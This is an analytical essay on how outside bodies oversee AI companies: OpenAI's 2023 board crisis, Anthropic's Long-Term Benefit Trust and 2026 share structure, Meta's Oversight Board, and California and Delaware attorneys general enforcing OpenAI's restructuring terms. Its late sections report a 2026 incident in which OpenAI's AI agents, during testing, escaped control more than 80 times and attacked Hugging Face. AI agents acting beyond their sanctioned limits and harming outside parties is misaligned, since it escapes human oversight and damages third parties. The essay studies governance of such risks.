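On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board." The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as board chair, and he resigned the same day.

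Investors and employees had no legal say in the decision to remove Altman, but they pressed the board to reverse it. One investor, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. The sale was in doubt without Altman, so employees had a financial reason to want him back as well as loyalty to him. By Monday nearly all of them had signed the letter threatening to leave.

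The employees' threat to leave was believable because they would have lost very little by moving to Microsoft. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computing power and had rights to use its technology. Late on Sunday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. According to the employees' letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them.

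Sutskever then changed sides and signed the letter. On Tuesday night the board agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

The board had authority over the CEO's job, but not over the staff, the money or the computers, all of which could move to Microsoft or stay there. Toner reportedly told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. That position is coherent for a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technology. But if the staff had left, they would have continued the same work at a company with no nonprofit above it, so holding out would probably have defeated the board's purpose.

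The directors had also prepared badly. They warned Microsoft only minutes in advance, explained little to the staff and went through two interim chief executives in three days. A later review by the law firm WilmerHale found that they had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. A board that gave a specific public reason and had a successor the staff respected might have survived. This is one case, and perhaps an unusually unfavorable one for the board.

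The directors' legal power still gave them leverage, since nobody could force them to resign. Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, and the new board had to commission the review. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. OpenAI restructured in 2025 and now has a different arrangement.

### How Anthropic's trust works

Two months before that crisis, Anthropic had announced its own attempt to give outsiders control of a board. It argued that stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, while the general public, which bears many of the risks of advanced AI, cannot. Anthropic's directors may consider the public's interests because the company is a public benefit corporation, but that status does not make them answer to anyone who represents the public. Anthropic created the *Long-Term Benefit Trust* to fill this gap.

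The trust has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and trustees have since elected their own successors for one-year terms. Morley, Berger and Simmerman write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments and consider their views. All three were outside lawyers for Anthropic when it designed the trust.

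Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, while governors of the EU's national central banks serve at least five years. The short term threatens the trustees' independence less than it might because fellow trustees, not the company, decide who is reappointed. Still, turnover has been fast. Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still serving in October 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, had joined. Nine months later, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) named four trustees, and Cuéllar was not among them. The three besides Shah were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty.

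That makes at least five departures from five seats in about three years, or roughly one per seat. This rate is above the threshold at which Cukierman and colleagues began to suspect that a central bank was dependent. It is weak evidence here, since trustees with other careers may leave for reasons unrelated to the company. But a trustee who stays three years has little time to learn when to believe a company's technical reassurances.

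The trust's power comes from its *Class T* stock, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. At first it was to choose one of five directors, rising to three as time passed or the company raised more money. By 2026 it had four of seven seats. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version of the charter, found that Anthropic had to give the trust five days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock with at least half the votes. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) adds that Anthropic must also notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. These rules address part of the problem that mergers and asset sales create. Five days is not long, but the trustees can replace directors without anyone else's votes.

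The trust cannot itself stop a release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes it as able to halt company decisions, but Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, according to the company's share filing, the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Both can be right if the trust acts through the board. If the trustees think a new model is dangerous, they can ask the company for information, though it may withhold some, for example to protect customers. They can then press the directors they appointed to delay the model, and replace any who refuse. The board would still have to vote for the delay, and management would have to carry it out. This would take too long to stop a release only days away, unless directors who expect to be replaced act before the trustees have to replace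 them.

A vacancy can also remove the trust's majority on the board. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, took the trust's fourth seat in April 2026. In May another trust appointee, Jay Kreps, resigned, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, when loops wrote. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties. By this account, the trust's appointees had outnumbered the others for only a few weeks. They were not yet a majority in February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

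### How stockholders could overrule it

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct it. Morley and his co-authors describe three procedures for changing the trust's powers. First, the trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. Second, the trustees and directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, because after that the trustees would almost be bargaining with themselves. Third, a large enough majority of stockholders could impose a change without the trustees' consent, a procedure Anthropic calls a "failsafe."

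When Anthropic announced the trust, it did not state the majorities needed to change it, only that they would rise as the trust gained power, because experience would reduce the need for changes and the stakes would be higher. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts the requirement before November 2025 at 75% of the voting power, excluding non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own shares. This figure is tentative because an AI model that checked the entry only partly confirmed it, as the source also described a second route that needed majorities of the founders' and preferred stock.

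Critics focused on the failsafe. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic cited the trust as evidence that it would put safety before profit, but had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If stockholders can rewrite the trust when enough of them agree, it can restrain them only when too few agree to change it.

That goes too far if the threshold really was 75%. Holders of slightly more than a quarter of the votes could then protect the trust, and the founders and employees who had supported it might well have been able to. A body whose members choose each other also needs some outside check, because it could otherwise damage the company for years. Lohmann's case for making overruling difficult but possible applies here too, though less well if investors are most tempted to interfere when a very profitable model is at stake.

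The charter seemed to give the trust much stronger protection. As loops read it, nothing in the charter let other stockholders override the trust, and converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes. The failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement. If stockholders could change that agreement so that they chose the trustees, the trust would lose its independence even though its share remained and kept all its powers.

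The company can enforce the same agreement against the trustees, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Morley and colleagues present this as a way to hold the trustees accountable. The trust exists to benefit the public, but the agreement gives members of the public no right to enforce it.

### What the 2026 share filing changed

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new structure, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. The company described it in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* of 26 October 2026, the document American companies file before they sell shares to the public. The filing lists five classes of stock.

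| Class | Main holders | General votes | Special power | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | 49.9% together | None | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires | None | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% | None | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
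| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Votes on certain limited matters | No |

Class F is a single share, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. Its vote decides most questions put to stockholders, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their jointly owned company.

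The founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to Lichtenberg, or almost 1.7 billion together. That is about 10% of the company, since the 847 million shares held by Anthropic's charitable fund are about 5%. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stock. If they all do, they will own about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the general votes.

Anthropic says in the filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the aim was to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. There is a good argument for this, because public investors who dislike a costly delay could otherwise vote out the directors they elect, and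 perhaps in time win the majority needed to change the trust. Founders who give away most of their stock also have less to gain from a rushed release than investors do, although 2% of a company worth $1.5 trillion is $30 billion.

But the trust was supposed to restrain the company's leaders as well as its investors, and two of the founders are the company's chief executive and president. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The filing's cover is compatible with this conclusion, as it states that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, and Popular AI describes the employees' Class E votes as covering specified protections.

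| Action | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Choosing a new trustee | The trustees in office, after consulting the company |
| Removing a director the trust elected | The trust |
| Converting the trust's share to ordinary stock, under the charter before the offering | The trust and large majorities of several classes |
| Changing the trust's powers, under the 2023 design | The trustees and the stockholders, or a large majority of stockholders alone |
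| Overruling the trust after the offering | The founders and the employees, on Mowshowitz's reading |

On this reading, the founders can't overrule the trust by themselves, and public investors can't overrule it at all. The power to override it has moved towards the company's leaders and employees, which makes the trust safer from a hostile investor but more exposed to the company's chief executive. At OpenAI, Altman and the staff defeated a board they had no legal power to remove. A similar alliance at Anthropic would have a legal way to override the trust.

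The protection employees add depends on what share of them must agree and whether they would ever refuse. They are an extra veto player in Keefer and Stasavage's sense, and their preferences may differ from the founders'. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they might defend the trust against founders who had stopped caring. But most own stock that could lose value during a long delay. They also work for the founders, and managers influence who is employed and therefore who can vote.

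A vote has an advantage over what happened at OpenAI because the founders would have to ask for it and explain to thousands of people why the trustees were wrong, probably with the press watching. That could deter them in a doubtful case, though winning support may not take long, since OpenAI's employees made up their minds in a weekend.

The trust should become more powerful as the founders leave, because Class F will eventually end and Class T has no expiry date. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which slows any attempt to take over the company through elections. The filing also covers the possibility that the Class T stock ceases to exist or passes to someone with no commitment to the mission, in which case directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Anthropic's stated reason for this provision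 is to keep "long-term flexibility if circumstances change."

Mowshowitz criticizes the trust on different grounds, saying it looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. Its membership partly supports him. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, while the four serving in October 2026 came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Such people may be better at standing up to a chief executive. Stubbs also advises the government on scientific questions. They would still depend heavily on the company, or on experts they hired, to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

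As of 7 October 2026, Anthropic had not published two documents that would answer many of the remaining questions. One is the trust agreement, which loops thought must contain the way to dismantle the trust. The other is a voting agreement that the trust has signed, which might require it to choose directors in a particular way. The trust has no duty to make public filings of its own, and loops hoped that the share offering would lead to both documents being published.

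The 33 exhibits to the filing did contain other facts that affect a vote. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12% and that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. This means founders do not always give up the votes when they donate stock to charity.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has a much narrower role but better protection within it. Meta, then called Facebook, set up the board in 2020 to review its decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. The company pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has already contributed. It put in $130 million at first and promised another $150 million in 2022.

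Members can serve up to three three-year terms. The trustees formally appoint members and can remove them for breaking the board's code of conduct, but not for how they decide cases. Changing the board's charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board. A member who rules against Meta therefore has more job security than an Anthropic trustee with a one-year term, and far more than an American commissioner since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

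Meta has promised to carry out the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. In May 2021 the board upheld Meta's decision to suspend Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that the suspension had no time limit. Meta then set a two-year limit. It accepted the ruling even though the case was politically risky and the board had returned the hardest part of the decision to the company.

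The Oversight Board's recommendations about general policy are only advice. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticized Meta for acting hastily. Meta could make these changes without dismissing a board member or amending the charter, because it writes the rules that the board applies. Meta removes fewer posts under the looser rules, and the board has to judge those removals by the same rules.

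The irrevocable trust has a similar limit. If $150 million lasts three years, the board costs about $50 million a year, a tiny sum for Meta but one that nobody else is likely to pay. Meta can't take money out of the trust, but it could get rid of the board by declining to add more and waiting for the money to run out. The board's members know roughly when that would happen.

Meta probably tolerates this much independence because the board can do little harm to its business. Restoring a post or explaining a suspension does not delay a product or change who runs the company. Anthropic's trustees could do both through the directors they elect, so Anthropic's leaders and investors have far more reason to want a way to overrule them.

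## State attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

Meta could let its Oversight Board run out of money, and a large enough group of Anthropic's stockholders may be able to overrule the company's trust. OpenAI had less freedom when it set out in 2024 to end its nonprofit's control of the business, because the nonprofit is a charity and the attorneys general of two states could go to court over what happened to it.

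### Why a charity can't drop its purpose

A charity has no owners, unlike an ordinary company, whose stockholders can agree to sell it, close it or change what it does. A charity's directors hold its assets for a stated purpose and may not turn them to private profit, even by unanimous vote. OpenAI had pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to making AI that benefits humanity, according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

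A charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous or scattered to enforce its purpose themselves, so the law gives that job to the state attorney general. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so both states had authority over it. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity." California's attorney general supervises charitable trusts and protects their assets, and this authority covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.

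Elster argued that a society usually has no outside party to hold it to its commitments, but a charity has one, at least in law, in the state attorney general. Campaigners wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit, and cited Blue Cross of California as a precedent. Blue Cross, a nonprofit health insurer, moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

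### How the plan changed

From 2019 the nonprofit managed OpenAI's commercial company directly, so the nonprofit's board could dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that nonprofit status had made it difficult for OpenAI to raise capital and pay employees in shares. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit funded charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority stockholder. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their influence over the business, because they supervise charities, not companies.

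Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, when news of the restructuring plan first came out, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

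Jennings's office credits the reversal to prompting by the two attorneys general. They probably deserve much of the credit, since a lawsuit from either could have delayed the restructuring for a long time. But OpenAI may also have wanted to fend off a takeover bid from Elon Musk, which special powers for the nonprofit would have helped it do. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the original plan, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was already considering such powers in February 2025.

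OpenAI completed the revised restructuring, which it called a recapitalization, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth around $130 billion.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract between Attorney General Bonta and OpenAI's nonprofit, contains California's conditions. Delaware issued a statement of no objection based on largely the same commitments. The California agreement has no expiry date and ends only if both parties consent in writing. Either party can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

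| Term | How long it lasts | Who can enforce it | How it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | While it holds its special Class N stock | The Foundation and the attorneys general | The Foundation gives up the stock or agrees to weaken it |
| Company directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Until someone amends the company's charter | The Foundation and the attorneys general | A charter amendment that the Foundation approves |
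| The Safety and Security Committee can halt releases | No end date | The Foundation and the attorneys general | The Foundation's board changes the committee's authority after notifying the attorney general |
| The committee's chair and one other director sit only on the Foundation's board | No end date | The attorneys general | A new agreement with each state |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice of major changes | Until both parties end the agreement | The attorneys general | A new agreement with each state |

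According to Not For Private Gain, the Foundation shares its power to remove directors with stockholders, who can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If the Foundation voted its 26% of the shares against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. If new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake to 15%, that requirement would fall to 78%. The Foundation would still choose the replacements.

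The Foundation could lose its control more easily by giving it away. Its rights over directors last only while it holds the Class N stock, and the agreement lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to keep that stock. Giving it up would probably count as a change of control, so Bonta would get notice and could argue in court that the directors were betraying the charity's mission. The contract adds little more than this notice period, and the main protection comes from ordinary charity law.

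Directors of a public benefit corporation must usually balance profit against its purpose, but on "safety and security issues," OpenAI's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests at all. A breach of this rule would be difficult to prove. A director who votes for a risky release because it will make money can say that wide access to the product serves humanity, and a judge would need evidence of the director's actual motive. OpenAI has also not published a definition of safety and security. Not For Private Gain expressed regret that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

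### The committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. Unlike OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, it can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A separate contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. OpenAI must send the attorney general that contract and any material amendment.

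The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he may attend its meetings and see the information its directors see. The agreement names him as the first chair but sets no term for him or the other members, and it does not stop the Foundation's board from replacing them. OpenAI must notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the requirement does not mention changes in membership. The committee's authority is therefore better protected than its members, whereas at the Federal Trade Commission before 2026, the members were better protected than the agency's authority.

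There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said there had been no pushback. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed or for how long, so the delays may have done little harm to its business.

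The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a gap in this arrangement, because the harm occurred during testing, before there was any release to halt. The committee's remit also covers development, so it could have demanded better safeguards if it had known of the danger. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required." After the models crashed an internal server, the company patched it and resumed testing on 7 July. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

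Not For Private Gain questions whether the committee can do this job, because its members are part-time directors and there is no public sign that it has staff. Under the agreement, the company must supply the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if there is a dispute. The Foundation could therefore demand a team of full-time investigators. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, seems to see less need for such a team. Asked at the same trial about safety researchers at the nonprofit, he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company "ensures safety."

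The Foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost it about $2 billion. It will also receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable stake. The Foundation's directors can't keep these gains for themselves, but they may feel responsible for the charitable work the money would fund.

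### Two boards with mostly the same members

OpenAI had a year to arrange for a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. The campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement, but calls it the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI wanted good publicity after the Hugging Face attack.

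Christiano is well qualified to judge whether a model is dangerous, but his influence is limited. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, all except him and Kolter, also sit on the company's board. To remove a company director, the two of them would need at least four votes from people who work alongside that director.

OpenAI added two of those nine directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, in July 2026. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain thinks may create conflicts of interest. The agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who is an employee or manager, so OpenAI meets the requirement if "independent" is defined narrowly as not holding either role.

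Directors who sit on both boards are supposed to put the mission first when they act for the Foundation, and they must attend annual training on their separate duties. The training may help an honest director notice a conflict, but it doesn't give the Foundation a separate view of the facts, because nine of its directors will have heard the company's case for a release before they consider the Foundation's position.

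EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian civic groups, called the overlap a threat to independent oversight and asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the agreement. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) lists its requests, including an independent valuation of the charity's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public. The coalition also suspected that OpenAI had withheld important facts during Bonta's review. Proof of this would matter legally because Bonta's promise not to object depended on complete and accurate information. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked in October 2025 how it would keep the Foundation independent.

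OpenAI's restructuring reduced the nonprofit's control, and an attorney general would find it much harder to undo now than it would have been to block in 2025. Investors have put money into the new company, and employees hold its shares. A public offering would make reversal harder still by adding thousands of stockholders who had no part in any deception.

### The dispute over the mission's wording

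*OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of quietly removing "safety" from its mission statement as part of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain, also a critic of the company, found no public change to the mission since the restructuring and rated OpenAI compliant on this term.

These accounts differ mainly about timing and which text counts. The agreement preserves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation as it stood in October 2025, and requires the company to have an identical mission. It does not control how OpenAI describes its purpose elsewhere, and it would not undo an earlier change. The Delaware Department of Justice still describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology. The company must also publish its 2018 charter, which promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that is close to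 building AGI first. Not For Private Gain points out that this promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it may not be legally binding.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, tried to enforce its original purpose himself by suing it and its investor Microsoft in 2024. He sought over $130 billion. OpenAI called the suit "baseless," and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told both attorneys general that Musk was colluding with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to attack the company, The Sacramento Bee reported.

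In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's claim that OpenAI had taken his money and then abandoned its mission, because he had waited too long to sue (The Sacramento Bee, 2026). The verdict removed a large obstacle to a public offering but left open whether OpenAI had broken a promise. It also showed how fragile private enforcement of a charity's purpose can be. Musk was a donor who could afford any lawyer, and he also runs a competing AI company. Few other people could have brought such a case, and those who could might also have had motives of their own.

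The trial still produced evidence that the attorneys general can use, including Kolter's and Taylor's testimony. EyesOnOpenAI drew on this evidence when it asked Bonta to investigate a contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras. *OpenAI Report Card* alleges that Altman and two other OpenAI leaders personally owned shares in Cerebras at the time.

### California sues the Foundation and the company

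On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that hundreds of AI agents carried out the attack over about two and a half days, and that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

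OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

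The complaint's title page cites two laws, one that prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and one that lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. The title page does not cite charity law or the 2025 agreement, and the opening paragraphs, which set out the state's case, do not mention the agreement either. Bonta could still use the agreement as evidence, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the first law if it violates another legal duty. But he did not base the case on a breach of the agreement, and he could have sued a company with no charitable parent on the same two grounds.

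This does not make the agreement worthless. Most of its terms concern OpenAI's structure, and a security failure does not by itself violate a rule about who appoints directors. The most relevant term, the duty to consider only the mission on safety, would be the hardest for a court to apply. The agreement sets no penalties, but under the unfair competition law, Bonta can ask for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the alleged violations. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted each misled customer as a violation, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion.

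Bonta could still bring this lawsuit after OpenAI accepted his conditions, because a clause in the agreement reserves both parties' rights in any other litigation. A judge could also order specific changes to how OpenAI tests its models, which the agreement can't do directly.

The dispute over information reflects less well on the agreement. OpenAI had promised to make senior executives available to meet Bonta's office quarterly and to provide timely information about its operations. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta still had to issue subpoenas, and that the complaint accuses the company of answering them with "just a smattering" of public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If the accusation is accurate, a year of regular access did not give the state a clear picture of what was going wrong.

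The lawsuit also puts Bonta in an awkward position because his office protects the Foundation's charitable assets, and any penalty the Foundation pays will come out of them. Naming the Foundation as a defendant makes sense if its directors failed to supervise the company, but a court could better protect the public by ordering the directors to supervise it than by taking money meant for charity.

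### If the attorney general loses interest

The agreement binds the office of attorney general, so it survives a change of officeholder. But California and Delaware both elect their attorneys general, and a successor with other priorities can decline to enforce it, since nobody can easily force an attorney general to sue. Similarly, in 2025 the acting U.S. solicitor general stopped defending the laws that protected independent commissioners.

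A successor could also end the California agreement by mutual consent, since OpenAI would presumably agree. Doing so openly would attract attention, so it would be easier to leave the agreement in place, skip the quarterly meetings and let the 21-day notices expire without a response.

Even a committed attorney general would have to react quickly to those notices. They cover a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, any material loss of the Foundation's special rights, and a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice period starts only once OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. But the agreement gives the attorney general no veto, so stopping a change would mean persuading a judge, probably within three weeks. Jennings's original review took more than a year, and Bonta's took about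 a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Three weeks is enough time to request an emergency order but far too little to repeat those reviews.

Staffing may limit California's oversight more than time does. The Foundation pays for outside experts only when they review a change that requires notice. The state has to pay for any other help, including experts who can tell whether an executive's account of a safety test makes sense. The November complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, and they may have other cases, while OpenAI can assign as many lawyers and engineers as it likes.

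California also has an economic interest in OpenAI's goodwill. The agreement's preamble mentions thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state, and OpenAI's first commitment is to keep both headquarters there. An attorney general might hesitate to provoke a company that could threaten to leave. This concern did not stop Bonta from suing, though a successor facing a weaker economy might give it more weight.

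Having two enforcers reduces the risk. Delaware Public Media (2025) reported that Jennings's office would monitor OpenAI every quarter alongside California's, and that she said she was "not shy" about suing. If each state had a one-in-four chance of electing someone who ignored the matter, and the two elections were unrelated, the chance of both doing so would be one in sixteen. The true figure is probably higher, since the same political mood or lobbying could affect both offices. If both did lose interest, the Foundation would have to enforce its own rights against a company whose board includes nine of the Foundation's eleven directors.
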